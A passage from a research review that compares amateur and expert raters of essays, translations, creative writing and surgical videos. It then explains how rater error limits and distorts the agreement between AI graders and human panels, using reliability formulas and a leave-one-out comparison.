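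These results apply only to the crowdworkers who passed the test. Another 30 failed, so the experiment doesn't show that crowdworkers in general score like professionals, and a study that recruits them without training or testing lacks this filter. Feedback probably mattered as well. The scores Attali's 14 new raters gave each essay fell within three neighbouring points, whereas in a 1961 study 53 untrained readers gave every one of 300 essays at least five different ratings on a nine-point scale.

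A 1992 experiment by Shohamy and colleagues compared ten teachers and ten non-teachers as raters. Half of each had been trained, and all four groups of five were highly consistent. But Attali points out that the results do not show how well each rater agreed with the others, so they give little reassurance about any one untrained rater.

In Attali's group, results on the qualification test also predicted later accuracy, with a correlation of 0.73 among the 14 trainees. The seven with the lowest test results had a median correlation with the reference scores of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the seven with the highest. With so few people, the true relationship could be much weaker, perhaps as low as 0.3, though removing the worst trainees beforehand would normally weaken the observed correlation. Trainees who reported previous grading experience did not do significantly better or worse on the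 test. All the essays answered a single question, however, while professional raters have to apply their training to new ones.

### Credentials and test results in live scoring

Experiments don't show whether the same pattern holds when scores count and raters work for weeks. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) examined the scoring of English tests that about 1.7 million American pupils took in spring 2017. To monitor their accuracy, 1,329 raters were given responses that had already been scored, and the study used the 644,670 scores they gave. Each response was a short piece of writing or research worth 0 to 2 points. On average, raters were a point off the existing score on about one response in seven.

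Palermo separated the sources of these errors with a statistical model, which in its simplest form is

$$y_i = \beta_0 + u_{\text{team}} + u_{\text{question}} + u_{\text{rater}} + u_{\text{response}} + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the absolute difference between a rater's score and the expert score, and $\beta_0$ is the average difference. Each $u$ is the amount by which a particular team, question, rater or response makes the difference larger or smaller than average, and $e_i$ is the remainder. Responses accounted for 22% of the variation, raters and questions for about 3% each, and teams for less than 1%, so some pupils' answers were hard for almost everybody to score. Raters tended to make more errors on answers with varied sentences and sophisticated vocabulary, and on answers by younger children.

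The 3% figure covers only steady differences between raters, so it understates the share of errors that raters cause. The remaining 71% of the variation, in $e_i$, includes every case in which a normally accurate rater misjudges a particular answer or has a bad day. The steady differences are not trivial either. Palermo's estimates imply that a rater one standard deviation better than average makes about 10 one-point errors per hundred responses, and a rater one standard deviation worse makes about 22.

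Palermo found no detectable effect of credentials or experience on raters' accuracy. Raters with higher degrees were no more accurate than those with a bachelor's degree, nor were veterans of nine or more scoring projects more accurate than newcomers, or current teachers more accurate than other raters. Working the evening shift did have a detectable effect, making raters slightly less accurate.

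Results on the qualification test predicted later accuracy only slightly. To pass, raters had to match the expert score on at least seven of the ten responses in a set, with no score two points off, and they had two sets in which to do it. Raters who were two points off in one set but passed on the other later made about two more points of error per hundred responses. For every ten percentage points more agreement with the experts on the test, later error was lower by less than one point per hundred responses.

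A more accurate test might have predicted more. Ignoring the rule about two-point errors, a rater who would match the experts on only 60% of all responses has a 38% chance of matching them on at least seven out of ten, and a 62% chance of doing so at least once in two attempts. On a single set of 50 responses with the same 70% pass mark, the chance of passing falls to about 10%. Palermo also had no data on how the people who failed would have scored, and the test should have identified those people most clearly.

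*An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring* (Ricker-Pedley, 2011) used a longer set to test raters for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. The 45 raters scored 75 pre-scored responses and then another 100. Those who were more accurate on the first set tended to be more accurate on the second. Together with Attali's results, this makes a reasonable case that a rater's tested accuracy is a better guide to later accuracy than credentials are.

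Two features of Palermo's data limit what the null results on credentials can show. First, all the raters had at least a four-year degree, so the finding on education compares one degree with another. It does not contradict the biology experiment, in which people without any degree were the least accurate. Second, Palermo studied only short-answer questions and left out the essays from the same tests. Meadows and Billington's examiners had their advantage on longer answers, so experience was least likely to matter on the questions Palermo studied. Palermo, who works for a company that scores tests, argues that states should review rules requiring experienced raters or teachers because these rules raise costs. The evidence supports that for short answers, but a state would need to test it separately for essays.

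### What kind of experience counts

An earlier British study of experienced examiners found that years in the job was the only personal characteristic associated with better marking. Royal-Dawson and Baird point out that exam boards rehire reliable examiners and drop unreliable ones, so long service partly reflects having passed earlier checks. Long-serving examiners may mark well because experience improved them, or they may have been kept on because they were good from the start.

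*All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal* (Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou, 2024) follows raters over ten years of a Finnish speaking test for second-language speakers, using data from 104 raters, 45 rating sessions and 59,899 examinees. Raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, and how much depended on the type of experience. Raters who skipped sessions were more likely to be inconsistent.

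Lamprianou and colleagues found something similar among 18 raters of an English writing exam. Raters who had lost touch with other raters were more likely to give unreliable scores, regardless of their past experience. Raters may need regular contact to keep to a shared standard, but those who skip sessions may also be less committed to begin with, and neither study assigned anyone to stay away. In either case, "ten years' experience" in a description of a panel is little evidence of reliability unless the experience is recent and continuous. The drift toward leniency also complicates comparisons between AI graders and benchmark scores from different years.

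### Whose mark counts as correct

As in Texas, accuracy in these studies means agreement with someone else's judgement. Royal-Dawson and Baird write of the chief marker on the English test that "there is no higher authority who could mark more accurately". They mean this as a definition, so if a graduate read an essay more perceptively than the chief marker, the difference would count as the graduate's error.

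This may matter for an essay, though it hardly matters for a biology question with one right answer. NFER notes that researchers dispute whether one examiner can hold a whole standard in mind. The definition may also favour professionals, because years of training and correction from senior examiners may have taught them those examiners' preferences along with the standard. This could explain some of their advantage on the Shakespeare tasks, but Royal-Dawson and Baird's data cannot separate it from better judgement.

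Raters can agree with one another and still differ from the marks set by senior examiners. In a 2008 study that NFER describes, Baker and colleagues had English and Australian raters mark 200 reading scripts and 200 writing scripts from the same national test for 14-year-olds. Two senior English examiners had agreed a definitive mark for each script. On reading, the Australians' marks gave the same level as the definitive marks for 68% of scripts, compared with 57% for the English raters. On writing, the figures were 41% and 56% respectively.

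The raters were consistent among themselves, and the two countries' patterns of marking were very similar, but neither group matched the definitive marks well. The training may have been too short or the mark scheme ambiguous. The two senior examiners may also have been wrong. Baker and colleagues could have looked into this by comparing the senior examiners' marks with the mark that most raters gave each script, but they did not.

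## Amateur and expert judgements of translations, writing and skilled performance

The amateurs in the exam-marking experiments nearly always had a mark scheme, practice scripts and some training. People who judge translations, stories or surgical videos online usually get a page of instructions or a short video, and nobody has settled the correct scores in advance. Researchers therefore compare the amateurs with experts. They check how closely the two groups' scores agree and whether both groups rank the work in the same order, since a developer comparing AI systems may need only a ranking.

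### Professional translators and crowdworkers

WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems, ranks its entries by human ratings. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rescore leading entries from 2020 and human translations of the same news articles.

WMT had used 115 crowdworkers to score Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 100. They compared each translation with a human translation of the same passage, without using the Chinese original. Freitag and colleagues instead gave six professionals the Chinese and the English side by side. The professionals highlighted up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence, and labelled each by type and severity. A major error, such as a phrase with the wrong meaning, added 5 points to the segment's score, a minor error added 1, and a trivial punctuation error added 0.1.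 A segment too garbled to analyse scored 25. The translation with the lowest average score did best.

The crowdworkers' and professionals' rankings agreed no better than chance. Nine translations appeared in both rankings, which agreed on the better one in 18 of the 36 possible pairs. The crowdworkers ranked the human translation last, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation.

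That comparison changes the raters and the procedure together, so it can't show which of them mattered. But Freitag and colleagues also had new crowdworkers and another six professionals score the translations on one scale, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), with the original text in view. Going by the published averages, this is how many pairs each group put in the same order as the professionals who marked errors:

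| Raters and procedure | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters, 0 to 100 | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

Professionals who gave a single overall score produced almost the same ranking as those who marked errors. Most of the disagreement over Chinese therefore seems to come from who the raters were. Some of it may be noise, because three professionals scored each segment but only one crowdworker did.

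Amateurs did better in the German results. Using the scale from 0 to 6, crowdworkers ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the professionals. They did much better than WMT's own raters, who for this language pair were a mix of researchers and translators rather than crowdworkers. WMT had collected less than one rating for every two segments and had rated different documents for different systems, which may explain its poor result better than the raters' backgrounds do.

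The crowdworkers' main mistake in German concerned a translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers favour literal translations because they are easier to check. The crowdworkers also saw smaller differences between translations, with averages of 5.31 for the best German translation and 4.85 for the worst, compared with 5.16 and 3.32 for the professionals.

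The choice of raters also affected how good automatic graders appeared. Freitag and colleagues compared the scores from programs entered in WMT's translation-scoring contest with both sets of human scores. For German, the programs' average correlation was 0.54 with WMT's ratings and 0.88 with the professionals' error scores.

### Telling human text from machine text

As language models became more fluent, untrained readers lost the ability to recognise their writing. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed 780 crowdworkers five passages each and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. The passages were stories, news articles and recipes. The crowdworkers were right 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, when it was GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. Even with GPT-3, they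 chose "definitely" in about half of their answers.

Clark and colleagues then examined 150 of the explanations that crowdworkers gave for their answers about GPT-3. Comments on form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments on content. GPT-3's spelling and grammar were already good, so crowdworkers could not use them to identify its text. Crowdworkers also disagreed about whether features such as formality indicated a human or a machine author.

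Brief training barely helped. Another 1,170 crowdworkers got advice on what to look for, three practice passages with the answers explained, or three pairs of human and machine passages to compare. The practice passages worked best, but they raised accuracy only to 55%, and the gain was not statistically significant for stories, news or recipes separately. This is weak evidence against training in general, because the training was much shorter than in Attali's experiment and Clark and colleagues did not use it to exclude anyone.

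In 2021, Karpinska and colleagues tested whether people who can't tell who wrote a story can still judge how good it is. They asked crowdworkers and English teachers to rate stories by people and by a language model. Only the teachers' ratings distinguished the human stories from the model's, though the crowdworkers did better when they saw both kinds side by side. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites this result as one reason some have stopped using crowdworkers.

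Reiter (2023), in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, describes a similar decline in agreement between therapists and lay people. Both groups judged short counselling replies that restate what a client has said. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.74 for replies by GPT-2 and 0.44 for replies by GPT-3. Reiter suggests that the better model's faults were subtler or that its fluency misled lay readers.

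Both groups also gave lower ratings to the same replies by real therapists when these appeared among GPT-3's replies rather than GPT-2's, and the drop was considerably larger for lay people. A lay panel's score for a text can therefore depend on what else the panel reads.

### Trained writers and lay readers on AI prose

These experiments used models that are long out of date. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, tested later ones on literary prose. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from the same instructions, which included 20 samples of each author's work. In a second condition, Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained GPT-4o further (fine-tuned it) on the books of 30 of the authors.

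The same 28 writers then acted as expert judges, though never of their own passages. They and 131 college-educated lay readers saw pairs of passages, one by a human and one by AI, and chose the better-written one without knowing which was which. Three writers and five lay readers judged each pair, and each group's majority vote counted as its verdict.

| | Trained writers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
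| Chose the human passage over AI working from instructions | 83% | 44% |
| Chose the human passage over fine-tuned AI | 38% | 31% |
| Agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.41 to 0.67 | 0.07 to 0.22 |

Before fine-tuning, the trained writers clearly preferred the human writing, while the lay readers were split roughly evenly. The lay readers favoured AI in 56% of 150 pairs, a majority small enough to be chance, although Chakrabarty and Dhillon write in their abstract that these readers consistently preferred AI. The lay readers also hardly agreed with one another, so the figure may reflect the lack of a shared preference more than a taste for AI prose.

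After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing. The fine-tuned condition used fewer authors and only one model, but those differences probably don't explain the 45-percentage-point shift in the trained writers' preference. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrases that had let the writers tell AI prose from human prose.

The judges' written reasons fit this explanation. Lay readers mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. The trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images, and they often pointed to the same flaw independently. One lay reader complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences. The complaint is fair if it is about how pleasant the passage was to read, but it would be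 a mistake, caused by not knowing Wallace's work, if it were about how well the passage imitated him.

The writers' judgement has limits too. They were judging passages by people with the same kind of education, so their initial preference for human prose may partly reflect a taste that such programmes teach. One writer, after learning that AI had written a passage they preferred, admitted they had looked mainly for readability. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), an earlier paper by Chakrabarty and colleagues, includes a case in which all three expert readers preferred a fine-tuned model's imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte to a trained writer's. One reader found the model's version heavily stylised but more coherent.

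### Creativity judged without a rubric

Chakrabarty and Dhillon let their judges decide what good writing was. Psychologists who study creativity have a formal version of this approach, the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Experts in a field independently rate a set of works for creativity. They get no rubric or training, and they compare the works with one another instead of with an outside standard. The researcher then checks whether the experts agree and averages their ratings.

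This reverses the practice of exam boards, which train raters so that they don't use private standards. In *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries explain the technique as a way to avoid the dispute over how to define creativity. In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) go further and argue that the collective opinion of a field's experts defines what is creative in that field at that time. On this view, amateurs who disagree with the experts are wrong by definition, just as a graduate who disagreed with the chief marker was.

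Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, tested whether amateurs could replace experts. College students had ten minutes to write a three-line science-fiction poem of fewer than 17 syllables. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated 205 of these poems. The students gave higher ratings than the poets, and the two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22, so they would have chosen very different poems as the best.

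The students as a group had a stable view of the poems that differed from the poets' view, so random error was not the main cause of the disagreement. Ratings from ten students were unreliable, at 0.58 on an index where 1 is perfect consistency, compared with 0.83 for the ten poets. But the average of all the students' ratings reached 0.94 and still bore little relation to the poets' ratings.

The result was different for short stories. *Expertise, Domains, and the CAT* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) reported that ratings of 205 stories by ten professional writers and by 106 students correlated at about 0.71. Kaufman and Baer think this is too low for decisions about individuals but perhaps high enough for comparing groups, such as testing which of two teaching methods produces more creative stories.

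The agreement depended on having a very large panel. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013), in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, drew 100 random groups of ten students from the same data. The groups' ratings correlated with the professional writers' ratings at 0.56 on average, with a range from 0.22 to 0.76. A researcher who recruited only ten students could have concluded that amateurs were nearly useless or fairly good, depending on which students took part.

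Even in small groups, people with some relevant background gave ratings that correlated much more strongly with the professional writers' ratings than the students' did. The correlation was 0.86 for nine English teachers, 0.91 for twelve students of creativity research, 0.80 for ten future primary school teachers and 0.77 for ten future English teachers. As in exam marking, people without the full credential came close to the experts.

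Some background seems to help with poems as well. Kaufman and Baer describe an earlier study in which gifted high school students with a strong interest in writing rated 28 poems, and their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.78. Some people who are not expert poets can therefore rate poems much as experts do, although this was a smaller and different set of poems.

Showing amateurs what experts value may also work. Kaufman and Baer cite a 2005 experiment by Dollinger and Shafran, in which five people with graduate training in psychology looked at sample drawings with artists' scores before rating 20 new drawings. Their ratings of overall creativity correlated with those of five artists at 0.90. The experiment seems to have had no untrained comparison group, so the raters might have agreed with the artists even without seeing the samples. This kind of training breaks the rules of the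 consensual assessment technique, but Kaufman and Baer accept it for amateurs if the researcher shows that the results match those of untrained experts.

### Where crowds have matched experts

The best-known evidence in favour of amateurs comes from Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast*. They paid crowdworkers to label short pieces of language, for example by rating how much joy or fear a news headline expressed, and compared the results with existing expert labels. For the headlines, the average of about four crowdworkers' ratings matched one expert's in quality. Averaging helps because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Most adults can recognise fear in a headline, so the expert had little special knowledge to contribute.

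Several studies found that crowds could rate surgical skill. Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues (2015), in *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills*, filmed twelve surgeons of varying experience closing a pig's bladder with a surgical robot. Fifty crowdworkers, paid 75 cents a video, and seven expert surgeons scored each video on general skills. The crowd's average scores correlated with the experts' at 0.95, so the two rankings must have been very similar. The crowd finished in under five hours, while the experts took two weeks.

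A 2022 review, *Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills*, by Olsen, Genét and colleagues, found 32 studies of this kind. Most reported moderate to very strong correlations between crowds' and surgeons' ratings, but six found questionable agreement or none.

In more recent studies, crowds have been poor judges of complicated operations. *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023) used 64 clips from eight keyhole operations in which surgeons removed a cancerous oesophagus. At least 30 crowdworkers, who had watched a training video, and two specialists scored each clip out of 20. Both groups' scores averaged 14.34, but the specialists' ranged from 7.5 to 19.5 and the crowd's only from 12.8 to 15.6. Agreement on individual clips was 0.18 on an index where 1 is perfect.

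The specialists' scores were also more strongly related to blood loss, which nobody had to judge. Higher scores went with less blood loss, with a correlation of −0.81 for the specialists and −0.39 for the crowd. This suggests that the specialists saw real differences that the crowd missed, but with eight operations both figures are very imprecise, and neither group's scores tracked the surgical team's experience.

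Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023), in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, asked 149 volunteers from a Danish patients' association to watch videos of surgeons removing a simulated prostate. Five surgeons were novices at robotic surgery, five had experience of other robotic operations and five had experience of this one. Two specialists could tell the novices from the most experienced group, but the volunteers could do so on only one of three parts of the operation. When asked whether they would trust the surgeon to operate on them, the volunteers said yes after 49% of the novices' videos and 52% of the most experienced surgeons' videos.

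A crowd can fail to match experts because the experts disagree with one another. *Crowdsourced assessment of ureteroscopy with laser lithotripsy video feed* reports on 30 videos of an operation to break up stones in the urinary tract. The scores of 487 crowdworkers were mostly unrelated to those of five specialists, but the specialists' overall scores did not agree with one another either.

### What separates the two sets of cases

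Most of these studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a cause. The 2013 paper by Kaufman and colleagues includes a more direct test, in which 15 professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students looked at pictures of the same five mousetraps and rated each one on more than one quality.

The psychology students' average ratings of the five mousetraps correlated with the engineers' at 0.79 on whether a trap would work, but at only 0.29 on overall creativity and close to zero on whether the design opened up new ways of thinking about the problem. The engineering students agreed fairly well with the engineers about originality, at 0.71, while the psychology students did not. Amateurs can judge whether a trap would work by imagining a mouse in it, but they need to know other designs to judge whether it is new. The experiment illustrates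 this idea but doesn't prove it, because with only five traps, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.79 about one time in ten.

The translation results fit the same idea. Nearly half of the errors that professionals marked in the Chinese-to-English translations were mistranslations, and most of those were major. A mistranslated sentence can be good English, and then only someone who understands the Chinese will notice the error. Clark and colleagues' crowdworkers had a related problem because they looked for spelling and grammar errors, which GPT-3 rarely made.

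A clear criterion can make up for some missing knowledge. Before cutting anything in a gallbladder removal, a surgeon should expose certain structures well enough to identify them, a step called the critical view of safety. In *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*, Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017) used a tutorial to teach crowdworkers to recognise it. On 40 short videos, the crowdworkers' ratings of this step had a correlation of 0.89 with those of five surgeons.

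Both groups gave 16 videos high marks for technique but judged that the surgeons in them had, on average, failed to complete the safety step, so the crowdworkers were not simply rewarding surgeons who looked skilful. Few people without medical training would have known to look for this step, but they could see whether it was there once they knew what it looked like. Ketel and colleagues' crowd had to rate broader qualities, such as efficiency and tissue handling, and a short video may not be enough to teach people what efficiency looks like in an operation on the oesophagus.

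Some familiar qualities of a text are still hard to judge. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a 2020 study which found that crowdworkers could rate several aspects of a text but had great difficulty judging whether it was useful or repeated itself. Raters have to read carefully to notice repetition, and they need to know what the reader needs to judge usefulness.

The correlation between a crowd's scores and true quality also depends on how much quality varies in the sample. Suppose a crowd's average score equals a surgeon's true skill plus a random error that is typically 1 point. If skill typically varies by 2 points among the surgeons, the crowd's scores will correlate with true skill at 0.89. If skill varies by only half a point, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the crowd's errors are the same size.

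Olsen, Konge and colleagues make this argument about the earlier surgical studies, many of which used simple exercises and compared experienced surgeons with complete beginners. The novices in their own study were urology trainees who might soon be learning the operation. The same effect could partly explain the fall in agreement between therapists and lay people that Reiter describes, if GPT-3's replies were more uniform in quality than GPT-2's. In translation, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that the studies supporting the use of crowdworkers tested older systems, and warns that their findings may not apply to newer, better ones.

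## How rater error changes the agreement figure

In the surgeon example, the crowd's correlation with true skill depended on the size of its errors relative to the differences in skill. The same arithmetic limits how closely an AI grader can agree with human raters, and explains how a panel can be very reliable and still reward the wrong things.

### Random error and the reliability ceiling

Imagine a pool of similar raters, such as everyone who could pass a certain qualification test. Let $P$ be the average score that the whole pool would give an essay. One rater's score for the essay is

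$$X = P + e$$

where $e$ is that rater's error, perhaps from a lapse of attention or a personal dislike of the topic. Suppose the errors average zero and are unrelated to $P$, to other raters' errors and to the AI grader's scores. The reliability of a single rater's scores, $R_1$, is the share of their variance (a measure of spread) that comes from differences in $P$:

$$R_1 = \frac{\text{Var}(P)}{\text{Var}(P) + \sigma^2}$$

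Here $\text{Var}(P)$ is the variance of $P$ across essays and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors. $R_1$ is also the expected correlation between two raters from the pool, because their scores have only $P$ in common.

Now let $A$ be the AI grader's score. A correlation is a covariance (Cov), which measures how far two sets of scores vary together, divided by the standard deviation (SD) of each set. The rater's error leaves the covariance unchanged, since it is unrelated to $A$, but it increases the spread of the human scores, so the correlation shrinks:

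$$\text{Corr}(A,X) = \frac{\text{Cov}(A,P)}{\text{SD}(A)\,\text{SD}(X)} = \text{Corr}(A,P) \times \frac{\text{SD}(P)}{\text{SD}(X)} = \text{Corr}(A,P) \times \sqrt{R_1}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. Because $\text{Corr}(A,P)$ cannot exceed 1, the agreement figure cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. If $R_1$ is 0.50, an AI grader that reproduced $P$ perfectly would correlate with one rater's scores at about 0.71.

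Adding raters raises the ceiling. The average of $k$ raters' scores still contains $P$, but the variance of its error falls to $\sigma^2/k$. The reliability of the average, $R_k$, is therefore

$$R_k = \frac{\text{Var}(P)}{\text{Var}(P) + \sigma^2/k} = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

The version on the right is the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts a panel's reliability from that of one rater. If one rater's reliability is 0.50, the formula gives 0.67 for two raters, 0.83 for five and 0.91 for ten. The ceilings are the square roots of these figures, 0.82, 0.91 and 0.95, so each additional rater raises the ceiling less than the one before.

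Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, with simulated scores for 10,000 responses whose true scores were known. They compared one AI grader's scores, which correlated with the true scores at 0.91, with the averages of different pairs of raters. The AI grader's correlation was 0.69 with raters who correlated with each other at 0.40, and 0.86 with raters who correlated at 0.80. The formulas predict both figures. The AI grader's scores were identical in the two comparisons, so the difference came from the raters and not from the AI grader's quality.

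The ceiling can also show how much of a poor result comes from rater error. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling for data in which some items have more ratings, or more disagreement, than others. In one example, a program predicts how listeners will rate the quality of speech recordings. Across all 2,500 recordings, its correlation with the average ratings was 0.87 and the ceiling was 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives 0.92 and 0.56. Unreliable ratings therefore explain part of the drop, but the program also did worse on the distorted recordings.

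A rater's severity counts as random error when different raters read different essays, as in most live scoring. Differences in severity then add to $\sigma^2$ and lower the ceiling. If the same raters read every essay, a severe rater shifts every average equally, which does not affect a correlation.

### What averaging cannot remove

None of this requires $P$ to be the right score. It is only the score on which the pool would settle, and a pool can settle on something other than the construct. A slightly longer model makes this visible:

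$$X = aT + bS + e$$

$T$ is the construct, such as writing ability, and $S$ is an irrelevant feature that all the raters on the panel respond to, such as length or ornate vocabulary. The raters give $T$ a weight of $a$ and $S$ a weight of $b$, so $P$ is now $aT + bS$. As before, $e$ is random error. For simplicity, let $T$ and $S$ be uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, so that the variance of $P$ is $a^2 + b^2$.

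Suppose a group of amateurs gives both equal weight, with $a$ and $b$ at 0.5, while a group of experts has $a$ at 0.7 and $b$ at 0.1. The error variance is 0.5 in both groups. A single amateur's reliability is (0.25 + 0.25)/(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5), or 0.50. A single expert's is (0.49 + 0.01)/(0.49 + 0.01 + 0.5), also 0.50. Members of each group agree with one another equally well, but the groups differ in how closely their scores follow the construct. For the average of $k$ raters, that correlation is

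$$\text{Corr}(\bar{X}_k, T) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + \sigma^2/k}}$$

where $\bar{X}_k$ is the average score.

| Raters on the panel | Reliability, either group | Amateurs' correlation with $T$ | Experts' correlation with $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

It would take 49 amateurs to match one expert, and no number of amateurs could match two experts. Averaging removes $e$ because the raters' errors differ, but it does not remove $bS$ because all the raters share it.

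The choice of panel can also reverse the ranking of two AI graders. Suppose the first measures $T$ perfectly, while the second copies the amateurs' equal mixture of $T$ and $S$. Against the average of five amateurs, the first gets a correlation of 0.65 and the second gets 0.91, so a developer who had only the amateurs' scores would choose the second. Against the average of three experts, the first gets 0.86 and the second gets 0.69.

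Reliability cannot reveal the problem because it depends only on the sum $a^2 + b^2$ and the error variance, so ratings that reflect only an irrelevant feature can be as reliable as ratings that reflect only the construct. This probably happened with the students who rated science-fiction poems, whose average was extremely reliable but had little relation to the poets' average. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found the same pattern in ratings of news summaries, where an expert panel and a crowd panel were both reliable but barely correlated with each other. A panel of AI graders can have this problem too. In a small exploratory comparison with clinicians, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that combining judgements from several companies' models improved reliability without bringing the verdicts closer to the clinicians'.

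This limits what a result near the ceiling can prove. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives the same ceiling and concludes that an automatic estimator near it probably has little room for true improvement. That is correct for predicting $P$, but an AI grader meant to measure $T$ could reach the ceiling for the amateurs' scores and still correlate at only 0.71 with the construct.

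The weights in the example are invented, and real experts need not have the smaller $b$. Attali's professional raters depended more on essay length than the newly trained crowdworkers did. An "irrelevant" feature may also be a useful clue. If $T$ and $S$ correlated at 0.5, as they might if better writers also wrote more, an unlimited panel of these amateurs would reach 0.87 instead of 0.71. To estimate $a$ and $b$, researchers need evidence from outside the panel, such as the same writer's performance on a second essay or a surgeon's results in the operating theatre.

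### Why AI graders seem to exceed human agreement

Researchers sometimes report that an AI grader agrees with humans better than humans agree with one another. Often, they have compared the AI grader with a panel's average score but compared the human raters with one another individually. The average contains less random error than any one rater's scores, so it is easier to agree with.

Suppose five raters have a single-rater reliability of 0.50, and an AI grader's scores correlate with $P$ at 0.65. The AI grader is worse than a single rater, whose scores correlate with $P$ at 0.71. The panel's average correlates with $P$ at 0.91, so the AI grader's correlation with that average will be 0.65 × 0.91, or 0.59. Two raters will correlate with each other at only 0.50, which makes the AI grader appear better than a human rater.

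A fair comparison holds out one rater at a time and measures how well that rater agrees with the average of the others. With four others, the expected correlation is

$$\sqrt{R_1 \times R_4} = \sqrt{0.50 \times 0.80} = 0.63$$

The AI grader would correlate at 0.58 with the average of the same four raters. Its apparent lead of 0.09 would become a deficit of 0.05, even though no one's scores had changed.

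*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a language model's correlation with the mean of 16 experts' scores against the average correlation among all 120 pairs of experts. It concludes that the model follows expert opinion more consistently than one expert follows another. The comparison is unequal, and with so many experts the mismatch is large. If pairs of experts correlated at 0.30, for example, a typical expert would correlate at 0.51 with the mean of the other 15.

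An AI grader's apparent lead over human raters grows as the raters make more errors. In Loukina and colleagues' simulation, the same AI grader exceeded human agreement by between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on the raters, and its lead was largest when the raters agreed least with one another.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied the fair comparison to three published tests of language models that judge computer code and text about it. In one, nine computer science students had rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28 between the model's scores and the median student rating, and 0.23 among the students. Holding out each student in turn and comparing their ratings with the median of the other eight raised the human figure to 0.40. The model no longer led, though with only 124 pieces of code, the gap between 0.28 and 0.40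 could be chance. Across the three tests, the models that had done best in the original studies all scored below the held-out humans overall.

Newer models did not consistently improve on these results. On readability, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached only 0.17 to 0.19. These figures measure how closely the models match students' opinions, so they do not show that the models judge readability worse than students do.

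Agreement figures can also mislead when they cover only items on which the human raters disagreed. On summaries of code that three raters had scored differently, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with one another was close to zero. The raters' agreement was bound to be low because the summaries were chosen for disagreement. He, Shan and colleagues then put a human in the model's place by holding out one rater and selecting the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The held-out rater had a similar lead, so the model's lead was not evidence of better judgement.

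AI graders can still match humans in a fair comparison. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all doctoral students, classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models do so too, all with the same written instructions. All but one older model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. Models and students also had trouble with many of the same texts, which Nakamura and colleagues attribute to ambiguity in the texts or instructions. Clearer instructions raised agreement, which supports that explanation. However, a shared misreading of some concept could also produce similar agreement and difficulty with the same texts.

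### Methods that take rater error into account

The fair comparison shows whether an AI grader does better than a typical rater, but developers may also want to know how well it predicts $P$ itself. Loukina and colleagues recommend a measure called PRMSE, for proportional reduction in mean squared error:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(A,P)}{\text{Var}(P)}$$

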